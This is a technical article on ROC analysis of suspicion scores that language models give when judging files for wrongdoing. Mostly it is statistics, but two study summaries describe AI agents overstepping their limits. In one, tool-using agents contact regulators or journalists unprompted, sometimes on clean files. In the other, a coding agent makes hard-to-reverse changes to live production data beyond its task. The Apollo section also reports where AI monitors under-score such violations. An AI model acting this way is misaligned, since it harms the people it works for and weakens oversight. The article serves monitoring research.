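# Graded suspicion scores from language models and the ROC curves drawn from them

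## From a yes-or-no verdict to an ROC curve

A language model can read a case file, such as a ledger or a set of board minutes, and answer whether it shows wrongdoing. It can also give each case a *suspicion score*, a number that is higher when the model finds wrongdoing more likely. The user of the score then chooses a threshold above which cases go to an investigator. Such scores are usually judged with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of wrongdoing caught and the share of innocent cases flagged at every possible threshold. The curve comes from signal detection theory, an offshoot of statistical decision theory that dates from the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes its use in experiments on sight and hearing, in baggage screening and in the reading of medical scans. Researchers have applied it to language models only recently, and mostly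 to question answering and ordinary classification, so there is little direct evidence about judgments of wrongdoing.

### A matched pair

Suppose a listed company pays a director's sister $180,000 a year for consulting. In one version of the file, the director declared the relationship, the other directors reviewed and approved the contract, and the company disclosed the sister's name and the amount in its proxy statement. In the other version, the payments are identical, but the director left his sister off the conflict-of-interest form, the board never saw the contract, and the company left it out of the proxy statement. The approved version is a *benign look-alike*, a case that resembles wrongdoing but is innocent.

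The pair follows a real rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*. It requires a US public company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director's immediate family has a material interest, along with its policy for reviewing and approving such transactions. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), charged the payments company Shift4 with failing to disclose that it employed two relatives of its executives and paid commissions to a third. Shift4 agreed to a $750,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A year earlier, the SEC (2024) had settled similar charges against the shoe company Skechers for $1.25 million. In both cases the violation was failing to disclose the payments to relatives, not making them. A small fact such as competitive bidding can also change the label, because the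 rule exempts contracts priced that way, so the concealed version of the file has to make clear that nobody else bid.

### What the verdicts leave open

When a model answers yes or no on each file in a few hundred such pairs, two numbers summarize the results. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrongdoing cases that the model flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of benign cases it flags.

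Both are needed, because a model that has learned to react to the word "sister" will do well on the concealed files. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, built matched tasks of this kind for scientific misconduct, changing only the feature that makes an act permissible. Across 18 model variants, the models chose the right label for 71.9% of the misconduct tasks and 41.6% of the innocent versions. They had 19 options, 18 kinds of misconduct and one for "ethical", so a wrong answer on an innocent task was almost always a false accusation, which makes the false-alarm rate about 58%. The hit rate is at least 71.9%, since a model that picked the wrong kind of misconduct had still flagged the case.

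Results can look very different when they are based on a model's actions instead of its verdicts. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave tool-using agents company documents with and without evidence of violations. The agents contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists in 13.0% of runs on the incriminating documents and 2.8% of runs on the clean ones. These figures are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but they don't measure verdicts on wrongdoing, because writing to a regulator is a much bigger step than answering "yes".

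Suppose two models judge the director's payments and many similar cases. Model A flags 73% of the wrongdoing cases and 23% of the benign ones; model B flags 50% and 7%. Model B accuses far fewer innocent people. It may read the files better, or it may read them as well as model A but require stronger evidence before answering "yes". Averaging a model's accuracy on wrongdoing cases with its accuracy on benign ones does not show which explanation is right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The same arithmetic applies to judging wrongdoing.

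### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations with a simple model of the judge. Each case produces a single amount of evidence, x, which varies from case to case and tends to be larger when there is something to find. The judge answers "yes" when x exceeds a fixed threshold, the *criterion*. Discernment is the distance between the distributions of x for the two kinds of case, and caution is how high the criterion is set.

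The textbook version assumes that both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with the same spread. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z(p) for its inverse, the point with a share p below it. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion has two conventions, which are easy to confuse. Landy measures it from the mean of the benign cases, as c = −z(F). Dong and colleagues measure it from the midpoint between the two means, as c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), so that zero is neutral and a positive value is conservative. On the midpoint scale, the labelling results of Tripathi and colleagues are at −0.4 or lower, and the outside contacts in *ToolAlignBench* are at about +1.5. These figures are rough because both pool many models, but the gap is large. Under either convention, z is infinite when a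 rate is exactly 0 or 1, as happens when a model accuses nobody innocent. To avoid this, Landy prefers always adding half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections).

A high criterion can be the best choice. Landy derives the best criterion for a judge who knows how common the signal is and how bad each error is. With d′ = 1.35, equally bad errors, and one wrongdoing case in every ten, it is d′/2 + ln(9)/d′ = 2.30 above the benign mean. A judge who used it would flag 1% of the benign cases and 17% of the wrongdoing cases, a hit rate that would make the judge seem useless to someone who saw only that number.

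The equal-spread assumption is convenient and often wrong. Concealed payments might range from the blatant to the barely visible, in which case the evidence for wrongdoing would vary more than the evidence for innocence. So take an invented example in which the evidence for benign cases is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence for wrongdoing cases is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.25. Put the criterion at 0.75, halfway between the means. Then

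F = 1 − Φ(0.75) = 0.227, and H = 1 − Φ((0.75 − 1.5)/1.25) = Φ(0.6) = 0.726.

That is model A. Other criteria on the same evidence give other pairs of rates:

| Criterion | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.885 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.227 | 0.726 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.500 | −1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2.25 | 0.012 | 0.274 | −2.25 | −0.60 | 1.65 |

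Model B is the row at 1.5. It has the same evidence as model A and differs only in its stricter criterion. Yet the textbook formula for d′, shown in the last column, gives 1.50 for model B and 1.35 for model A. The formula assumes equal spreads. When the spreads differ, a stricter criterion can raise the computed d′ even though the model discriminates no better. A single pair of rates is not enough to detect this error.

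### More than one point

The solution is to observe the same judge at several criteria. Landy gives two ways to do this. The experimenter can make the judge stricter or laxer from one block of cases to the next by changing the instructions, the rewards or the proportion of real signals. Or the experimenter can allow more than two answers, for example with a five-point confidence scale, which can be cut in four places. Each cut gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

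A suspicion score is a graded answer, commonly obtained by one of three *elicitation methods*. The *token log-probability* method subtracts the log-probability of the "no" token from that of the "yes" token at the point where the model gives its verdict. This difference is called the *suspicion log-odds*. In the *rating* method, the model writes a number or category on a scale set by the prompt, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. The *sampling frequency* method runs the same case repeatedly and uses the share of runs in which the model answers "yes".

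The *ROC curve* plots H against F as the threshold on the score moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, however the score was produced. Both rates rise from 0, where the model flags nothing, to 1, where it flags everything. Models A and B sit on the same curve, so they differ only in caution. A more discerning model would have a curve that bulges further towards the upper left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

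### The area under the curve

The usual one-number summary is the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, which many papers write as AUROC. It equals the chance that a random wrongdoing case outscores a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Dividing the area into thin horizontal strips shows why. Each strip's height is the share of wrongdoing cases with scores near some value t, and its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge, is 1 − F, the share of benign cases that score below t. The strips therefore add up to the chance that the wrongdoing case scores higher. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the same proof as an integral, and the proof does not require normal distributions.

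With normal distributions the area has a closed form. In the running example, the evidence for a random wrongdoing case minus the evidence for a random benign case is itself normal, with mean 1.5 and variance 1.25² + 1² = 2.5625, hence a standard deviation of 1.601. The difference is positive with probability

AUC = Φ(1.5/1.601) = Φ(0.937) = 0.826.

The AUC compares randomly chosen cases, so the concealed payments to the sister can be paired with any innocent file in the set, including travel claims and software licences, and are only occasionally paired with their own twin. A model could therefore rank nearly every twin correctly within its pair and still have a middling AUC, if some topics raise its scores for guilty and innocent files alike.

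A score that ignores the facts has an AUC of 0.5. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that caution cannot explain values below that, because a bias towards one answer shifts the criterion for all cases alike without changing their order. In his pilot work, a small commercial model was asked whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Its confidence ratings had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, so the model had the order backwards. Authorship is a different question from wrongdoing, but a suspicion score with an AUC of 0.3 would likewise mean that innocent look-alikes regularly scored higher than real offences. Ties and sampling noise also affect the AUC.

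### The slope on z-axes

Plot z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F, and the curve becomes a *zROC*. When both distributions are normal it is a straight line, and the table already contains it: each step of 0.75 in z(F) goes with a step of 0.60 in z(H). The line is

z(H) = 1.2 + 0.8 z(F).

The intercept is the distance between the means divided by the wrongdoing standard deviation, 1.5/1.25 = 1.20. The *zROC slope* is the benign standard deviation divided by the wrongdoing one, 1/1.25 = 0.80. Moving the criterion by one unit crosses a full standard deviation of the benign cases but only 0.8 of a standard deviation of the wrongdoing cases, which are more widely spread. If the spreads were equal, the slope would be 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that experiments on human recognition memory also find a slope of about 0.80. Fitting the slope to real scores is harder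 than reading it from a table, and the result is easy to misread.

z(H) − z(F) changes with the criterion whenever the slope differs from 1, so Cacioli also reports d_a, a measure of discernment that divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Here d_a is 1.325 at every criterion. In terms of the slope s, the formula is d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F)). Cacioli prints it with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the reciprocal of the slope.

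The slope matters in practice because two curves with the same area under them can still have different detection rates at the false-alarm rate an investigator can tolerate. Suppose the running example and an equal-spread model both have an AUC of 0.826. If false alarms are limited to 1% of benign cases, the running example catches 25% of the wrongdoing and the equal-spread model catches 16%.

### Changing the scale of the score

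Replacing a score with any strictly increasing function of it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a short proof. If S is the score and h is strictly increasing, then h(S) exceeds a threshold r exactly when S exceeds h⁻¹(r), so every threshold on the new scale flags the same cases as some threshold on the old one, and vice versa.

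Suppose the evidence in the running example is a log-odds, and someone converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The criterion of 0.75 becomes 0.679, but the hit rate stays at 0.726, the false-alarm rate at 0.227, and the AUC at 0.826. The zROC slope also stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the hit and false-alarm rates, even though the converted scores are no longer normal and the ratio of their standard deviations has changed.

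The curve is only guaranteed to stay the same if the function is strictly increasing. A decreasing function reverses the order and changes the AUC from 0.826 to 1 − 0.826 = 0.174. Rounding to the nearest ten never reverses the order of two cases, but it can give them the same score, and new ties can change the curve. The function must also be the same for every case. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasting models, notes that a ranking pooled over several stretches of data may not be preserved if each stretch is rescaled differently. The same could happen with suspicion scores if half the cases were scored under one prompt and half under another that pushes every score up.

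If two elicitation methods give different ROC curves on the same cases, they must order some of those cases differently, or one must tie cases that the other keeps apart. A difference in units alone cannot change the curve.

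## What a suspicion score is meant to grade

Two scores might order the same cases differently because they measure different things. A model asked how suspicious a file is could grade the probability that wrongdoing occurred, how serious the wrongdoing would be, how unusual the file looks, or how sure the model is of its verdict. Only the probability is meant to separate files that involve wrongdoing from files that don't.

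### Four quantities and five files

Consider five invented files. In one, an employee has charged a $14 private taxi ride to the company card and admitted it in an email. In another, money is leaving a pension fund for a supplier that may not exist. The evidence is thin, but suppose investigators later confirm a theft. Two more are the concealed and approved versions of the contract with the director's sister. In the last, a company pays $4 million to a private individual on Christmas Eve because a court has ordered it to, and the order is in the file. A careful judge might grade them like this:

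| File | Truth | Probability of wrongdoing | Severity if true (0–10) | Unusualness (0–10) | Verdict | Confidence in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | wrongdoing | 0.98 | 1 | 2 | yes | 0.98 |
| Concealed contract | wrongdoing | 0.85 | 5 | 4 | yes | 0.85 |
| Pension fund | wrongdoing | 0.40 | 10 | 6 | no | 0.60 |
| Approved contract | benign | 0.10 | 5 | 4 | no | 0.90 |
| Court settlement | benign | 0.05 | 8 | 9 | no | 0.95 |
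| **AUC** | | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.25 | | 0.33 |

The AUC comes from comparing each of the three wrongdoing files with each of the two benign ones. On severity, the pension file scores above both benign files, the concealed contract ties with its approved counterpart and scores below the settlement, and the taxi ride scores below both. Counting the tie as half, that makes 2.5 out of 6, or 0.42.

These files are deliberately extreme, and the columns would probably agree more in an ordinary caseload. But here the four orderings, and so the four ROC curves, differ before anyone has chosen between log-probabilities, ratings and repeated runs, so changing the elicitation method can't fix a prompt written for the wrong quantity.

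Some existing systems score probability and severity separately. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for its Gemini models that score each piece of content for both the probability that it is harmful and the severity of the harm. In one sample response, the "dangerous content" category has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for another version of the service, explains that its filters block on probability alone. In its example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might find the second sentence more severe. The rubric in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on the safety of chatbot advice, also rates the likelihood and severity of harm on separate seven-point scales.

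People find it hard to judge the strength of evidence separately from the seriousness of the alleged crime. In *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Pearson, Law and colleagues, 2018), mock jurors were more confident of guilt when the crime was more serious, independently of the evidence. According to the paper's abstract, prosecutors and other lawyers showed the same bias, but much less of it. Pearson Lab's *New paper* (2018), the group's own summary, adds that the mock jurors found cases a little convincing even with no evidence of guilt. A language model might have the same bias. To find out, a tester could keep the evidence fixed and change only the alleged offence.

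An investigator with limited time might reasonably look into the pension fund before the taxi ride, since multiplying probability by severity gives 4.0 for the pension fund and 0.98 for the taxi ride. This calculation requires separate scores for probability and severity, which the investigator can't recover from a single number that mixes them in unknown proportions.

A score for how unusual a file looks can miss common misconduct, such as small abuses of expense accounts, and flag rare but legitimate events, such as court-ordered payments of $4 million. Benign look-alikes are a particular problem, because the score will be almost the same for both versions of the sister's contract.

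### Confidence in a verdict

Psychologists distinguish a *type-1 judgment*, which is about the case ("is this wrongdoing?"), from a *type-2 judgment*, which is about one's own answer ("is my verdict correct?"). *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) collected both from three language models. Each model made a binary choice, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, then rated its confidence in it.

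Confidence is easy to mistake for suspicion when both are numbers between 0 and 1. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence thinks wrongdoing is very unlikely, but 0.95 looks like a high suspicion score. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, give the conversion. If c is the confidence and s is the probability of the positive class (here, wrongdoing), then

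s = c after "yes", and s = 1 − c after "no".

In the table, the conversion turns the confidence column into the probability column. Ranking by confidence puts the files in this order, from most to least suspicious: taxi ride, court settlement, approved contract, concealed contract, pension fund. Both innocent files rank above two of the three guilty ones, and the AUC is 0.33. Ranking by probability puts all three guilty files first, and the AUC is 1.00. The conversion keeps the order of the "yes" files but reverses the order of the "no" files, so the most confident "no" answers move from near the top of the list to the bottom.

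Sun and colleagues advise always converting. They tested nine models on three sets of binary questions, none about wrongdoing, and found that the converted scores ranked cases well. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.80, rescaled so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They don't report how much worse the unconverted numbers did. The formula also works only when a model's confidence in its chosen answer is at least 0.5. A "yes" with confidence 0.3 converts to 0.3, which contradicts the verdict, though fewer than 3% of the answers in their data had this problem.

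### Why type-2 results do not carry over

A type-2 ROC curve compares correct and incorrect answers instead of guilty and innocent files. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) defines it as plotting, at each confidence threshold, the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it. The type-2 AUC is therefore the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one.

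The model's only error in the five files is the pension fund, where its confidence is lowest, so its type-2 AUC is 1.00. The same five numbers have an AUC of only 0.33 when read as suspicion scores.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a model has model A's hit rate (0.726) and false-alarm rate (0.227) but reports 90% confidence in every verdict. Its type-2 AUC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. Its converted scores are 0.9 after "yes" and 0.1 after "no", and their AUC is (1 + 0.726 − 0.227)/2 = 0.75.

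Even when confidence follows the evidence perfectly, the type-2 AUC depends on how strict the model's criterion is. Models A and B both have a type-1 AUC of 0.826 and differ only in that B's criterion is stricter. Suppose they judge equal numbers of guilty and innocent files, and their confidence grows with the distance between the evidence and the criterion. Numerical integration then gives a type-2 AUC of 0.70 for model A and 0.66 for model B. Changing the proportion of guilty files can also change the type-2 AUC, because it changes the mix of errors, but it doesn't affect the type-1 AUC.

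Servajean and Servajean point out that a model that is better at the original task has more information for judging its own answers. A higher type-2 AUC may therefore reflect greater skill at the original task rather than better self-knowledge. They recommend a measure called meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ shows how much of the available information the model used. On every task, all three of their models used only part of it.

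A model's answers can become more accurate while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are correct. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave models word pairs in which the model had sometimes supplied the second word, and later asked where each word had come from. In the shorter version of the test, corrective feedback raised the d′ of Llama 3.3 70B from 2.01 to 2.28 but lowered its type-2 AUC to 0.34, which means that its errors usually had higher confidence than its correct answers.

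Type-2 AUC is undefined for a judge that makes no errors, as happened with GPT-5.5 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small pilot study. A good value in one subject also doesn't guarantee a good value in another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on multiple-choice exam questions, reports one model with a type-2 AUC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

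The zROC slope has the same problem. A type-2 slope, like those measured in question answering, compares errors with correct answers instead of innocent files with guilty ones. Since the errors include both false accusations and missed wrongdoing, a type-2 slope of 0.8 doesn't imply that guilty files vary more than innocent ones. Researchers can compute the type-1 values if they have the verdict and confidence for every file, but not from a published type-2 AUC or slope alone.

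### Severity scores for coding agents

In July 2026, the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested severity scores from 16 language models in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*. The models read records of AI agents writing software and graded each record from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

Researchers at Apollo began with real coding sessions, some of their own and some from a public dataset. A language model then edited each session to insert a failure of a chosen type and severity, such as leaking a password or deleting files without permission. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, which left 2,904. The edits didn't always match the intended severity, so several models that were told what the editor had inserted scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the scores to produce a reference score. The researchers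 adjusted this process until its scores agreed with their own intuitions in 99 of 100 sessions they reviewed by hand. The 16 judges were told which type of failure to look for, but not what the editor had inserted, where, or how severe it was meant to be.

Apollo reported two measures because users need different things from a score. Someone looking for the 50 worst sessions needs only the correct order, which Apollo measured using Spearman's rank correlation with the reference scores. Someone who reviews every session scored above 8 needs accurate values, so Apollo also reported the average absolute difference from the reference. If a judge scored every session exactly two points too low, its average error would be 2, but its rank correlation would be perfect and its ROC curve would not reveal the error.

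Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation of any single judge, 0.90, while GPT-5.5 came closest to the reference values. Averaging their scores raised the correlation to 0.91, with an average error of 0.85 points. Averaging different models worked better than running one model several times, because repeated runs cancel out a model's random errors but not its bias. Apollo picked the best combinations using the same data it evaluated them on, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

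The biases were sometimes large. One agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, on the grounds that it had done little harm, while GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. With a threshold of 7, Sonnet's score would count as a miss even though the model had found the violation. How unusual a session looks also seems to affect the scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro tended not to flag violations in sessions that looked like authorized work.

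Apollo warns that language models also produced the reference scores, so the results measure agreement with those models, not with an independent truth. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agreed with the reference. The evaluation reports no AUC values and concerns the severity of software agents' failures, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models would rank the probability of human wrongdoing.

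### When the label is disputed

So far every file has been either guilty or innocent. But suppose the company pays a consulting firm in which the director's sister owns a small stake. The disclosure rule covers only material interests, and two competent lawyers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether her stake is material. A suspicion score of 0.5 could then mean either that the facts are uncertain, which an investigation might resolve, or that it is unclear how the rule applies to known facts.

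*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when some items have more than one correct rating. It compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where a rater picks every answer that seems reasonable. A lawyer who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable can't show this in a forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced yes-or-no answers aren't enough to work out how many raters thought both were reasonable, even if the raters make no mistakes. Adding a "maybe" option reserved for these cases solves the problem.

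The way researchers collect labels can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models on judging whether online comments were toxic, and found that the usual validation methods picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for indeterminacy. In their simulations, a single rater per item gave a different decision from the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Using more raters helps. *UtilityBench* (2026), which ranks harms by their consequences, found that human and model rankings agreed more closely as it pooled more judgments. Pooling makes the average more stable, but it doesn't resolve a dispute about materiality.

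Disputed files also limit the AUC that even an excellent judge can reach. Suppose a share q of the guilty files and the same share of the innocent ones are disputed, and their labels are no better than coin flips. The best a judge can do is rank the clear files correctly and put the disputed ones in between. It then gets every comparison right except those between two disputed files, which it gets right half the time, so its expected AUC is 1 − q²/2. This is 0.98 if a fifth of the files are disputed and 0.875 if half are, as might happen in a test set made up of borderline cases. A tester can avoid this limit by computing the AUC on the clear files alone and checking separately whether the disputed ones receive middling scores.

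## Token log-probabilities

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Even when the model writes "yes", these probabilities show how close it came to writing "no", and the suspicion log-odds turn them into a score.

### From the prompt to the log-odds

A tester has to know where the verdict will appear to read the right probabilities. Without a fixed format, a model might begin with "Based on the documents" and give its verdict forty words later. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of confidence in models that handle images as well as text, fixes the position by ending the prompt with a prefix such as "Final answer:" and allowing only single-token labels after it. A prompt about wrongdoing could present the file, ask "Does this file show wrongdoing? Answer yes or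 no", and end with "Answer:".

"Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so the tester adds up their probabilities, then does the same for "no". Laubrock pooled spellings like this when he asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. He also counted only the probability that the answer was the complete word, which in English would stop the beginning of "nothing" from counting as "no".

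The score for one prompt is then

L = ln P(yes) − ln P(no).

The score L = log(P(yes)/P(no)) depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Sun and colleagues instead divide P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no), which is the logistic function of L and so gives the same ROC curve.

The order of the options can also matter. Laubrock's models often changed their answer when he swapped the two options, so he asked in both orders and averaged the log-odds.

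Take the two versions of the contract with the director's sister, with invented probabilities. For the concealed version, with "yes" listed first, the model gives 0.62 to "Yes" with a leading space, 0.05 to "Yes" without one and 0.03 to "yes", or 0.70 in all. The spellings of "no" add up to 0.24, and the remaining 0.06 goes to other words. The log-odds are ln(0.70/0.24) = 1.07. The other rows work the same way:

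| File | Listed first | P(yes) | P(no) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed contract | yes | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Concealed contract | no | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Approved contract | yes | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| Approved contract | no | 0.16 | 0.78 | −1.58 |

Averaging over the two orders gives 0.56 for the concealed contract and −1.17 for the approved one. As probabilities, these are 0.64 and 0.24.

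Listing "yes" first raises the score by 1.03 for the concealed contract and by 0.82 for the approved one. If the effect were identical for every file, the tester could ask in only one order and get the same ROC curve. Picking the order at random for each file would be worse than either, because if the concealed file got "no" first and the approved file got "yes" first, the gap between their scores would shrink from 1.73 to 0.80.

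Very small differences in log-odds may be numerical noise. When Laubrock ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, some scores differed by as much as 0.10.

### The probability of a whole answer

Some papers use "token confidence" to mean the probability of an entire generated answer, such as "failure to disclose". Multiplying the token probabilities would penalize long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), known as the *length-normalized* probability.

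This number reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the facts. Suppose a model gives all its probability to answers saying that the company hid the contract, split equally between those that begin with "failure", "undisclosed" and "concealment". The first token then has a probability of 1/3. If the answer has two more tokens, each with a probability of 1, the score is (1/3)^(1/3) = 0.69, even though every possible answer describes the same offence. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because all these descriptions lead to the same "yes".

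Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities are better than the confidence a model states in words. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify reviews, products and questions. The model's stated confidence (AUC 0.661) separated correct labels from incorrect ones slightly better than the probability of the label token did (AUC 0.623). Other studies have found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result can depend on the text before the answer.

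### The same answers in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and exam subjects. Each of the 20 combinations had 734 to 1,155 questions. They prompted each model for a short guess and the probability that it was correct, and the model wrote its guess after the marker "Guess:".

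From then on, the guess, the stated probability and the grade (correct or incorrect) stayed fixed. Kim and Kang fed each guess back to the model that had written it, after three different texts, and computed its length-normalized probability each time. In two of the contexts the model saw only the question, with the marker "Answer:" either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The third was the original prompt with "Guess:". These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

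| Text before the answer | Mean token score | Token AUC | Stated-confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Question, with "Answer:" in the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Original prompt, with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The AUCs are type-2 values, which compare correct answers with incorrect ones. Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability after the bare question, but token probability looks better after the original prompt, even though the models' answers and stated confidence are exactly the same. The better method changed between the first and last rows in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

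The mean score rose almost fivefold, and the token AUC rose by 0.189 from 0.568. A change of scale can't explain the higher AUC, because raising every score without changing the order would have left it the same. On average, the ranking must have changed for at least 19% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The token AUC rose in all 20 combinations.

Kim and Kang confirmed this by fitting the best order-preserving rescaling of the scores separately in each context. If only the scale had differed, the rescaled scores would have predicted correctness equally well in both contexts, but their mean squared error was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt.

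Most of the improvement came from the instruction to answer briefly. Adding it to the bare question, with "Answer:" in the model's reply, raised the token AUC from 0.549 to 0.722. The instruction probably helps because a chat model given only a question often replies in a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. Asking for a probability as well made almost no difference when the marker was "Guess:".

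The models had written their answers under the original prompt, which gave that prompt an unfair advantage. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the test with answers written under a different prompt. The token AUC was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 after the "Guess:" prompt and 0.775 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The AUC was highest with the answers' own prompt, but the "Guess:" prompt, which hadn't produced them, still did far better than the bare question.

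The effect also appeared in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in base models, which haven't had chat training. Their token AUC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations.

Suspicion log-odds are probably less sensitive to context than these scores. The answer is a single word, and subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes" cancels anything that makes both words less likely by the same factor. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, the AUC difference between the methods changed by only 0.043 on average, and the better method stayed the same. However, both prompts in that test already asked for a letter, and the difference still shifted by 0.173 and 0.122 for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Someone who rewords the prompt halfway through a caseload should therefore rescore some of the earlier files to check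 whether their order has changed.

### Scores close to certainty

Token probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, a problem called *saturation*. Sun and colleagues obtained "yes" and "no" probabilities from two of their models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the model and the questions, between 65% and 94% of the answers had a probability above 0.99. These probabilities still gave a slightly better ranking than stated confidence did.

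Saturation doesn't affect the ROC curve as long as the scores keep their full precision, but rounding them does. Log-odds of 10 and 14 both become 1.0000 when converted to probabilities and rounded to four decimals, as does every value above 9.9. In Sun and colleagues' test sets, which had at most 300 cases, four-decimal rounding left between 24 and 91 distinct levels of certainty.

Suppose rounding gives the top score to 40% of the guilty files and 5% of the innocent ones. The guilty-innocent pairs within this group make up 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of all such pairs, so the AUC can fall by at most 0.01. But an investigator who can accept only 1% false alarms has no usable threshold, because even the strictest one that flags any files flags 5% of the innocent ones.

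Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides the log-odds by a constant T. With T = 4, log-odds of 10 and 14 become 2.5 and 3.5, or probabilities of 0.924 and 0.971. The order stays the same, but rounding no longer makes the scores equal. For GPT-4o-mini, Sun and colleagues measured the share of cases a system could decide automatically with at most 5% errors. Temperature scaling raised this share from 0–5% to 63–75%, but only because they used a fixed grid of 200 thresholds. With exact thresholds, it would have made no difference.

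Information is also lost when the provider returns only the most likely tokens, for example the top 20. For a blatantly suspicious file, "no" may not be on the list. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9998 and the twentieth token has 0.0000001, "no" must be below that, so the log-odds are at least 16.1. Using this minimum as the score makes the score depend on whatever token happens to be twentieth, which could be a punctuation mark or another spelling of "yes". Dropping such files removes the clearest cases from the test. It is better to give them all the same top score, which creates ties but doesn't impose an arbitrary order on them.

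### When the first word is not the verdict

Log-odds can be high even when the model is unlikely to start its answer with either word. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.04 and "no" has 0.01, because the model will probably begin with "The" or "Based". The log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39, well above the 0.56 of the concealed contract. But 95% of the model's answers would start with some other word, and most of those might reach the answer "no".

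Laubrock guarded against this by adding up the probabilities of the two answer words. If a model gave them less than 30% in total under some condition, he left that condition out of his statistical comparisons. Two base models from Google's Gemma 3 family gave them 18% and 25% on a test about whether negated statements were true.

A high total doesn't guarantee that the first word matches the full answer. A model might write, "Yes, the payments to the sister are unusual, but the board approved them and the company disclosed them, so there is no wrongdoing." Log-odds scoring would treat this as a confident accusation. Benign look-alikes seem especially likely to cause such mismatches, because they look suspicious until the details are considered. A tester can measure how often this happens by letting the model finish its answers on a sample of files and comparing each final verdict with the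 sign of the log-odds.

### Reasoning before the verdict

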